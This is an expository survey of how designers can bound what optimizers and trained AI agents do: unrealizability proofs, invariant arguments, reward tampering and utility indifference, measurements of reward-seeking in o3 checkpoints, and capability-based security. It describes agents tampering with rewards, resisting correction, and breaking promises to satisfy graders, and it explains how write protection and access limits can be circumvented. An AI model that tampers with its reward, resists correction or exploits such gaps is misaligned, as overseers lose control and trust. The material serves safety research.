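The proof treats programs that add 2 separately from those that add 3. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and if two programs each keep even numbers even, running one after the other does too. So every program that adds only 2s ends on an even number, however long it is. By the same argument, every program that adds only 3s ends on a multiple of 3. A number one greater than a multiple of 6 is neither even nor a multiple of 3, so no program reaches it. If programs could mix the two operations, 2 + 2 + 3 would reach 7 from 0.

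The hard part is choosing which fact to prove. The results of these programs always leave a remainder of 0, 2, 3 or 4 when divided by 6. This rules out the excluded result, but it doesn't work as a step in the proof because it applies only to programs that start from a multiple of 6. After one program has added 2, the next starts from a number that isn't a multiple of 6. The rule that even numbers stay even still applies at every stage.

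Nagy and colleagues built a tool called Wuldo that constructs these proofs automatically. When people supplied the key facts, it proved 29 of 33 problems, including the lookup-table example and two others that require infinitely many inputs. When it had to find the facts itself with no guidance, it proved 5 of 9 examples written to demonstrate the logic and none of Nope's 132 problems.

They also found that the original claim that the logic can prove every true statement of this kind fails for programs with loops. Anything the corrected logic proves is still true, but failure to find a proof does not suggest that a workaround exists. In their tests, reusing facts that Wuldo had already proved about a language made later checks almost twice as fast, which could help a designer check several bans on the same language.

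### When the frozen part does the work

In the maximum example, the ban held because the grammar was weak. A ban can also hold because of the system around the optimizer's code. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) studies protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate their work. An engineer writes a *sketch*, a protocol with some expressions missing, and gives a grammar for each gap. The written parts correspond to F, and the possible ways of filling the gaps make up S.

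Egolf and Tripakis's tool, PolySemist, groups together expressions that give the same results in every state it has collected from failed attempts, then tries one expression from each group. If there are finitely many groups and none contains a solution, it can report that the problem is unrealizable. Egolf and Tripakis made 123 problems unrealizable by removing grammar rules, variables or actions, or by changing the fixed conditions. PolySemist identified 80 of them as unrealizable within an hour each, while the best earlier tool identified 16. Size affected these results too, with PolySemist identifying 46 of the 50 easy cases but only 13 of the 38 hard ones.

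Egolf and Tripakis divide the causes of unrealizability into two groups: either the grammar is too weak and a richer one would allow a solution, or the fixed parts exclude every solution under any grammar. For instance, if a fixed condition for an action is always false, the protocol can never take that action, whatever expressions fill the gaps.

The reason a proof holds matters to a designer. If the grammar is too weak, the ban may stop working when somebody adds an operation. If the fixed parts of the program exclude the behavior, the ban will still hold whatever new expressions the optimizer can use to fill the gaps. The payment program is an example of the second case if it has no other way to pay, because the bank accepts only one transfer a day.

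A problem can be unrealizable because the grammar excludes every solution or because no solution exists. If each gap depends on finitely many possible states, the designer can tell which by replacing the grammar with one that allows every table from states to results. If the problem is still unrealizable, no grammar would help. PolySemist also checks a protocol for one fixed choice of parameters, such as the number of computers, so a behavior that is impossible with three computers might be possible with four.

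In *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties*, Egolf and Tripakis (2026) changed 60 solvable problems to exclude the known solutions, as a designer does when banning every exploit seen so far. Their new tool determined that 54 of the changed problems had no other solution among expressions up to a size set by the user. An optimizer might still find a longer solution unless the designer enforces the same size limit on it.

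### Synthesis with forbidden symbols

A designer might also want a tool that is certain to find a workaround if one exists. *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2026) provides such a method, called SUPRA. The user marks some symbols as forbidden, which means they may appear in the specification but not in the program.

One example is a conference schedule. The Vampire workshop takes place on Friday and the PAAR workshop on Saturday, and today is one of those two days. The program must name today's workshop without using the symbol w, which the specification uses to say that a workshop is taking place. A permitted answer is "if today is Friday, Vampire; otherwise PAAR."

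An earlier method can get stuck on this problem because it may process the permitted symbols first and then need a condition containing w, which it can't write into the program. SUPRA processes the forbidden symbols first. Hajdu and colleagues proved that SUPRA finds a permitted program whenever one exists.

The theorem covers only programs without recursion, and the specification has to be expressed in first-order logic as the claim that a suitable output exists for every input. The program can always use if-then-else, with any condition built from permitted symbols, so SUPRA can't check the ban on conditionals in the maximum example. The theorem also assumes that a permitted program exists, and it gives no time limit. If SUPRA has found nothing after a week, the designer still doesn't know whether a permitted program exists. SUPRA is therefore more useful for finding a way around a ban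 than for showing that none exists.

### Properties that every combination preserves

The example about even numbers used a method that is sometimes a much easier way to prove that a ban binds. If all the inputs and constants have some property, and every allowed operation preserves it, then everything an optimizer can build from these parts has the property. Otherwise, there would be a smallest program that lacked it. All of that program's parts would have the property, so its final operation would have failed to preserve it, which contradicts the assumption about allowed operations.

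This argument holds for programs of any size, however well the optimizer searches. For the payment firm, the property could be "no supplier has received more than $1,000 today." An operation that sends up to $1,000 can violate it, because the supplier may already have received $1,000 that day. An operation that first checks the day's total preserves it. If this is the only operation that can move money, no program can violate the daily limit, whatever loops or conditions it contains.

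Logic gates give a clear example. A gate is *monotone* if changing one of its inputs from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. AND and OR are monotone, and so is any circuit built only from them. NOT is not monotone, because changing its input from 0 to 1 changes its output from 1 to 0. So no circuit of AND and OR gates can compute NOT, however many gates it has.

In 1941 the logician Emil Post published a complete account of what different sets of gates can build. One result involves five properties, all of which survive combination:

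- The function is monotone.
- It is *affine*, meaning that it is the exclusive or (XOR) of some of its inputs, possibly inverted.
- It is *self-dual*, meaning that inverting every input inverts the output.
- It outputs 0 when every input is 0.
- It outputs 1 when every input is 1.

A set of gates can build every Boolean function exactly when, for each of these properties, at least one gate in the set lacks it. Logicians call such a set *functionally complete*. Leaving out gates that are not in the set excludes no Boolean function.

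| Allowed gates and constants | A property that every circuit keeps | Can a circuit compute NOT x? |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, 0, 1 | Monotone | No |
| AND, XOR | Outputs 0 when every input is 0 | No |
| AND, XOR, 1 | None of the five | Yes: x XOR 1 |
| NAND (the inverse of AND) | None of the five | Yes: x NAND x |

In the second and third rows, the only change is a wire that always carries a 1. This wire makes every Boolean function available, though a reviewer could easily consider it harmless. AND and OR gates can also compute every Boolean function of the original inputs if a designer supplies each input with its inverse.

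Engineers use the same idea to build neural networks with guaranteed monotonicity, which here means that raising an input never lowers the output. In a simple network, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. If none of the weights is negative and the fixed function never decreases, each unit is monotonic, and so is a network made of such units. A lender could use such a network to guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if the other inputs stay the same. The guarantee holds for any weights that training produces, as long as none is negative.

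This rules out some useful networks. A common choice for the fixed function outputs 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With that choice and no negative weights, the score can't rise with income and then level off, because the slope can never decrease. The guarantee also depends on which inputs the lender supplies. If one is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, a higher income could lower the score by lowering that ratio. The lender would then lose the guarantee about income, even though the network would still be monotone in each input.

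### What the formal model leaves out

Each of these proofs is about a mathematical model of the program. The table about the maximum assumed that halving is exact. Many programming languages round down when they divide positive whole numbers, so half of 1 is 0. With that kind of halving, the program

x + y − (x + y) / 2

gives 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four test inputs, which are the correct answers. It fails elsewhere, for example on 4 and 0, where it gives 2. But rounding lets a program extract the binary digits of a number, and longer formulas can use these to compute the maximum of any two whole numbers from 0 up to a chosen limit. Real programs often have such a limit, because they store numbers in a fixed amount of memory. So the proof that subtraction and halving are harmless is correct for exact arithmetic, and a designer who relied on it for an ordinary computer could be wrong.

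Larger omissions are easier to make in practice. If the treasurer's model includes bank transfers but not the payment card, a proof that no program exceeds the daily limit does not cover card charges. A model that includes only a program's return value also omits the files the program writes and the messages it sends.

A proof about L(G), the set of programs that the grammar G generates, applies only if the optimizer can produce no other programs. An allowed operation that can run any command breaks this assumption.

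## Freezing the reward function: what reward tampering theory shows

The proofs in the previous section concern what an optimizer can build, but a designer can also ask what the optimizer would gain by building it. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function*, usually a program on a nearby computer, computes the reward. Many designers make this program read-only so that the agent can get reward only by doing the task.

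*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent gains by interfering with the process that produces its reward. It leaves out cases where a badly designed reward function gives high reward for the wrong thing, which an agent can exploit without interfering with the function.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

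reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where the user intends a to be 1 and b to be −1.

In one version, two tiles on the grid hold the values of a and b, and when the agent steps on a tile, its value flips between −1 and 1. The values start out wrong, so the function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the values. An agent that maximizes reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues call changing the values this way *reward function tampering*, and they also apply the term to walking around the user to avoid the correction.

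In another version, the agent can't change a or b. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile. The fake diamond stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In *input tampering* like this, the reward function is intact, but its input no longer matches the world.

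### What write protection removes

Everitt and colleagues analyze these cases with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Both conditions can hold only if the event lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence an event that isn't on such a path. It may also have no instrumental goal to influence an event that is on one, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

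When the reward function works from observations, an action can affect the reward in three ways:

- action → world → observation → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → camera → observation → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the top path. Making the reward function read-only deletes the arrow from the action to the reward function, which breaks the middle path. The bottom path doesn't contain that arrow, so it remains. Even when it is read-only, the function adds up whatever diamonds appear in its input, whether they are real or only pictures.

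The payment firm could have the same problem. Suppose its overnight search scores each version of the program by counting the invoices that the ledger lists as settled, and the counting code is read-only. A version could still get a high score by marking unpaid invoices as settled, without changing the counting code.

Write protection removes even the middle path only if it covers every way an action could change the reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. The player has no permission to edit the game but can still rewrite it, including the score, by playing it.

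Write protection can also stop the user from changing the reward function. If the designer freezes the grid's reward function at its initial values, nobody can correct it, and the agent will gather rocks for as long as it runs.

A designer worried that the agent will tamper with the camera might give the reward function a separate one. Everitt and colleagues point out that this can make tampering more attractive. An agent that tapes pictures over a shared camera also blocks its own view, which makes its other work harder. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one without losing its own view.

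### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Current-reward-function optimization* keeps the reward function editable but removes the agent's reason to edit it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite all of their own code. When planning, the agent predicts the states its actions would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. At time k, a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so a future function that gives more reward per rock adds nothing to the sum.

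The agent must also predict what it will do after its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by how they handle *time-inconsistency* (TI), the reversal of plans when the objective changes. A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later self will follow whatever reward function it has at that point, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its later self will keep following the current one.

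Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can deliver one object in each. Its current reward function gives 1 point for each rock delivered and takes away 1 point for each diamond. The user wants the opposite. The direct route leads past the user, who will correct the function. Walking around the user uses one step, and also flipping a switch that raises the reward for a rock to 5 points brings the total to two. The last three columns of the table show the score each kind of agent assigns to each choice when planning.

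| Choice | What the agent then delivers | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | 10 diamonds | 10 | −10 | **10** |
| Walk around the user | 9 rocks | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| Walk around the user and flip the switch | 8 rocks | **40** | 8 | 8 |

The standard agent flips the switch because eight rocks at 5 points each are worth 40 points. The other two agents don't, because they use the current reward function, which makes those eight rocks worth only 8 points.

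The TI-considering agent predicts that if the user corrects it, it will deliver ten diamonds, which its current reward function scores at −10, so it walks around the user. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will deliver ten rocks whatever happens, so it takes the direct route, where the user corrects it and it delivers ten diamonds instead. It accepts the correction because it wrongly assumed that being corrected would not change what it delivers.

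### Consequences for human correction

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from everyone. This is useful if the function is right and the danger is an accident or an intruder, but if the function is wrong, the agent resists the people trying to fix it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whether to use such an agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

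A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist or seek correction. Suppose the user stands one step away from the direct route. Visiting the user now leaves nine steps for work and scores 9, while walking past scores 10, so the agent walks past and delivers ten rocks. It also has no reason to avoid a tile that happens to flip one of the values if the shortest route crosses it. The designer therefore has to make sure that corrections reach the agent and prevent accidental changes to the values.

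A designer may choose one of these variants without realizing it. The standard learning algorithms SARSA and Q-learning estimate the value of an action differently. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available next. Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that some forms of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring.

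Both results depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not the reward function. For the TI-considering agent, it must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

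Some designs give the agent a reason to seek correction. A *direct learning* agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the user is one step off its route. If it guesses, its ten deliveries are worth 0 points on average, because each is as likely to lose a point as to gain one. Asking the user first leaves nine deliveries worth 9 points in total, so the agent asks.

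This agent relies heavily on the designer's account of how a user's behavior reflects the user's wishes. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with a strong interest in the user's preferences might forcibly interrogate the user.

A related design does not need such an account. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then optimizes that function. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the user, because the target depends on what would have happened without the manipulation. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

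### Remedies for input tampering

Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. The present function also gives points for fake diamonds.

One remedy is to base reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function of this kind that doesn't reward input tampering. In the grid with the fake diamonds, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. But a designer who can write this function already knows the solution and could program it directly. A useful version would have to reward success by many different routes, which is much harder to specify.

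Bill Hibbard suggested basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose one real diamond is in the goal area and the agent has taped up four pictures of diamonds. A function that counts diamonds in the camera image gives 4 points. Because the agent put up the pictures itself, a good internal model of the room still has one diamond in the goal area. A function that reads this model gives 1 point, so taping up pictures only wastes time.

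For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90% confident of one state and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If an updated model stores the numbers in the opposite order, an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behavior. So the agent might gain by altering its model of the world or by preventing updates to it. TI-ignoring planning removes this incentive too. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, since otherwise its beliefs contain nothing useful to reward.

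Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *decoupled approval* in 2020. The agent takes one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, chosen independently. Suppose a payment agent can either pay an invoice or hack the rating form. The supervisor rates paying at 1 and hacking at −1, but hacking adds 10 to the rating she enters that day.

If the agent always asks about the action it takes, hacking receives −1 + 10 = 9 and paying receives 1, so training favors hacking. With decoupled approval, the 10 points added by hacking go to whichever action the agent happens to ask about. If the agent hacks half the time, each action gains 5 points on average. Paying then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and hacking averages −1 + 5 = 4, so training favors paying.

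The method depends on the hack raising every rating by the same amount. Suppose a different hack turns every rating of hacking into 10 and every rating of paying into 0. Hacking then averages (−1 + 10) / 2 = 4.5 and paying averages (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so training favors hacking again. The method also requires the supervisor to rate actions the agent hasn't taken, without seeing their results.

### Removing permission and removing incentive

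Write protection, isolation and encryption take away an agent's permission to tamper. Everitt and colleagues don't expect them to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. They instead propose designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, so it has no reason to look for a weakness, however capable it is. These designs help only if the agent chooses its actions as the model assumes, whereas write protection works the same way for any agent, and a designer can use both.

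*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) shows how to remove one of an agent's incentives without understanding the rest of its goals. Armstrong imagines people who keep explosives next to an AI to destroy it if it turns against them. A capable AI that planned to turn against them would first take control of the detonator. He proposes changing the AI's utility function, which measures how good it considers each outcome, so that the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

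He ties the explosives to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, so that they almost certainly go off if X = 1. For each history leading up to X, let U₁ be the AI's average utility over the futures in which X = 1, and U₀ its average over those in which X = 0. If u is the original utility function, the new one is

- v = u when X = 0, and
- v = u − U₁ + U₀ when X = 1.

Both sets of futures now have the average value U₀. Armstrong proves that the probability that X = 1 does not affect the AI's decisions before X happens.

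Suppose the AI's utility is 50 if it survives and 0 if the explosives destroy it, and X = 1 has a probability of 90%. If the AI does nothing, its expected utility is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Cutting the detonator wire guarantees survival, but the effort subtracts 2 points, leaving 48, so the AI cuts the wire. Under v, the futures in which it is destroyed are worth 0 − 0 + 50 = 50. Doing nothing therefore scores 50, while cutting the wire still scores 48, so the AI leaves the wire alone.

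The AI has no reason to keep the detonator working either. If the wire is in its way, and cutting it loses no points while stepping around it loses 1 point, the AI will cut it. The theorem also covers only decisions made before X. Once X = 1, the correction is a fixed number that no action can change, so if there is any delay before the explosion, the AI again does better by cutting the wire.

Armstrong also considers an AI that redesigns itself. The rule that turns u into v works as a filter, and he suggests coding it centrally so that people can check that every new utility function has passed through it. He expects the AI would normally keep the filter, but warns that it could defeat the filter's purpose in other ways, such as by placing a higher value on defecting in situations where X never occurs. People who checked only the filter would miss this change.

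An agent could also avoid a penalty by building a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. In the payment example from the first section, the objective gave 50 points for a settled invoice and deducted up to 30 for each transfer, so splitting a $2,000 invoice scored −10. Suppose the program loses 5 points for setting up another program, and the transfer deduction applies only to transfers that the original program makes. The new program makes both transfers, and the original scores 50 − 5 = 45. The penalty is unchanged and still discourages the original program from making transfers itself.

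Indifference has the same weakness. Correcting an agent's utility function doesn't change the goals of other agents it builds, and it may have no reason to build agents that accept shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues therefore argued in 2015 that an agent designed to accept shutdown should have an incentive to pass this behavior on to any agents it creates. For the payment program, the treasurer could apply the deduction to every transfer of the firm's money, whoever makes it, but she would then have to trace what other programs do, as with the broadest version of her payment cap.

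Armstrong's method requires access to the agent's utility function. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Shutdown makes a course of events shorter, so such an agent wouldn't prefer to avoid it. This approach depends on training producing the intended preferences.

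### Do trained networks behave like these agents?

The agents in this theory plan by consulting an explicit reward function, which a trained language model may not contain. Rewards determine how the model's weights change during training, but afterward it can run without receiving any reward. Everitt and colleagues limit their claims to whether the training objective is right and leave open whether a trained model will pursue it.

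One reply, in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), is that although the reward of a model with frozen weights is "a kind of fiction," the model still acts as if it were maximizing the reward it had in training, so the theory can predict its behavior. That is too strong as a general claim. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. A prediction based on the reward function would have been wrong once the coin was somewhere else.

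Whether a model has learned to aim for reward therefore has to be measured. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that these beliefs change its behavior. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

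They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Each copy read about 20 million tokens of text. The documents described only what the grader and users prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate. If R is the share of answers written in the first style, the measurement is

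R(grader prefers the style, users don't) − R(users prefer the style, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the shares to log-odds, so that rates already close to 0% or 100% can still show a difference.

The two preferences must conflict. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that others shared it. For example, a model that read about the grader liking double quotes might use them to please users.

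Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified the party each model favored. They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often when what it rewarded conflicted with what users or leadership wanted. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

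Another test gave the model a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership values honesty | Documents say the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

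The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Breaking the promise doesn't require changing the grader, so write-protecting the grader wouldn't have prevented it. This isn't reward tampering, but the late version resembles the agents in the theory more than the agent that learned to run right.

These results come from intermediate versions without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 would have behaved this way. The growing difference is also not simply a rise in dishonesty. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before. Højmark and colleagues add that some feature of the documents might favor one party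 for reasons unrelated to what the model is pursuing.

They also tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also cite Anthropic's study of Claude Fable 5, which found internal activity that represented the grader. Suppressing that activity changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

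The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it during a training course and did not find it. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning of this kind always makes a model seek reward.

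Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework called *trait selection decomposition*, which measures the training pressures behind these changes. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning setups.

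One such pressure could come from the variety of the training tasks, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a model uses some habit in a share p of its attempts, earning r₁ on average with the habit and r₀ without it. Its average reward is

p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀ = r₀ + p × (r₁ − r₀),

so training tends to make the habit more common when r₁ is greater than r₀.

Suppose the developer can run 10,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, the model practices each kind 1,000 times and can become good at all of them. With 1,000 kinds, it practices each only ten times. A skill that helps with just one kind of task improves little in ten attempts, which keeps r₀ low. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could improve over all 10,000 attempts if it carries over from one task to another. Useful general skills, such as checking one's work, could improve in the same way, so variety doesn't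 favor only reward-seeking.

Developers often add variety to training to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin around would expose an agent that had only learned to run right, because it would start to miss the coin and lose reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against a reward-seeking model. If the model correctly predicts what the grader wants in each new task, it keeps earning high reward, so training does not penalize it.

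## Limiting what the system can affect: capability-based security

Designers can't yet reliably predict what a trained model will pursue, so a limit that depends on its goals may fail. They can also control what the program can reach. If the payment program has no connection to the bank, no version of its code can pay anyone, whatever the optimizer was trying to maximize.

### Access only through references

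On most computers, a program can use almost everything its user can. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that a game of Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but it can also read all its user's email. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*. The program has this access because of who runs it, not because anyone granted the access for a task.

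*Early Capability Architectures*, a history of capability systems, traces the word "capability" to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a file or another program, together with the right to use that object in certain ways. In a capability system, a program has no ambient authority and can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it.

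Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two file names to the copying program, which must open the files itself and so needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the system opens the two files first and passes the open files to the program. The program needs no other access to do its job, although an ordinary Unix system still gives it the rest of the user's access.

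In their model, a program can obtain a capability in three ways. Its creator can supply it at the start, another program can send it in a message, or the program can create a new object and receive a reference to it. Each way depends on an existing connection, which Miller and Shapiro summarize as "only connectivity begets connectivity."

Suppose only a travel-booking program can reach the firm's payment card, and no chain of references connects it to the payment program in either direction. Then no chain can ever form between the two programs, so no rewrite of the payment program can give it access to the card. Like the proofs about logic gates, this argument applies to every program in the search space, and nobody has to examine any of them.

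The argument applies to access through references, but some outside services also accept secrets, such as passwords. A password is only text, and a program can use any text it knows or can guess. If the payment program has an internet connection and finds the bank password in an old email, it can log in without holding any capability for the account.

### Permission and authority

A program's *permission* is what it may do directly to the objects it can reach. Its *authority* is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions.

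A rule that a program may not edit X limits its permission, but the program may still have the authority to change X indirectly, through other programs. Suppose the payment program may not edit the list of approved accounts but may edit a shared spreadsheet, and an update program copies new accounts from that spreadsheet into the list every night. The payment program can then add any account to the list by the next morning, even though a table of permissions would correctly show that it has no write access to the list. A write-protected evaluator has the same weakness if the optimizer can change what other programs feed into it.

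A program's authority depends on who may access what and on how the other programs behave. A designer can simplify the analysis by assuming that every program will do the worst its permissions allow. Miller and Shapiro note that if she then asks whether a program could cause some effect, the answer is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe." In the example, the answer is "maybe" even if the update program accepts only accounts that the treasurer has signed, because the assumption ignores this check. She could answer "no" after reading the update program's code.

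That "no" holds only while the update program keeps checking signatures, so the update program has to belong to the frozen part F from the earlier test. The designer should rely on a program's behavior only if the optimizer can't change it, and should assume that any other program will do as much harm as it can.

A limit on authority can also permit more than it appears to. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) proves that if the environment enforces capabilities, a skill (a third-party extension for an AI agent) can't acquire authority beyond the "transitive closure" of the capabilities it declares. The closure includes everything the skill can reach through those capabilities, directly or indirectly. A skill that declares access only to the shared spreadsheet could still have the list of approved accounts in its closure.

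### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a real case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

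The directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file but had authority to destroy it through the compiler. Nobody had altered the permission rules, and Hardy says the code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler wider access for another purpose. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it served both the customer and the company, and couldn't indicate which of them it was opening a file for.

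Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and engineers might add more. It could reject every file in the directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of permission to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

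In a capability system, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. The customer couldn't direct the output to the billing file without already holding a capability for that file. Each capability both identifies a file and authorizes its use, so the compiler can't use the company's permission to write to a file the customer has merely named.

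An optimizer could find a confused deputy without understanding it. Suppose the payment program can choose the file name under which a reporting tool saves a summary, and the tool is allowed to write to the folder that contains the spending limits. A search that varies the file name might overwrite the limits, and it would keep that name if the payment program then settled more invoices.

### Calculating how access can spread

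Programs can pass permissions to one another, so a program may later have permissions it lacks today. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could work out in advance which permissions a program could gain. They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. For example, one command lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

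They call a starting table *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every set of commands and every starting table. To prove it, they built a general-purpose computer out of the table. Rows stand for the cells of its memory, rights stand for the symbols stored there, and each command carries out one step. A particular right appears in a new place exactly when the simulated computer finishes. Deciding safety would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes, which Turing had proved impossible.

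Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a fully general tool but allows proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit that these systems are unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Limiting the number of objects makes every case decidable in principle, but the calculation may take far too long. Miller and Shapiro say that people often misread the result to mean that nobody can ever calculate how permissions will spread. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing simple rules for passing on permissions.

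The *take-grant model* has such rules. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes four:

- A program with the take right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- A program with the grant right over something can give it any right the program holds.
- A program can create a new object and hold any rights over it.
- A program can give up rights.

In this model, an algorithm can decide whether a program could ever obtain a given right. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the starting system, even though programs may create any number of objects.

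The answers can be surprising. Suppose an optimizer writes both a payment program, which may pay suppliers, and a reporting program, which may not. The payment program has the take right over the reporting program, so rights seem to flow only from reporting to payment. But the two programs can do the following:

1. The reporting program creates a container and holds the take and grant rights over it.
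2. The payment program takes the grant right over the container from the reporting program.
3. The payment program grants the container the right to pay suppliers.
4. The reporting program takes that right from the container.

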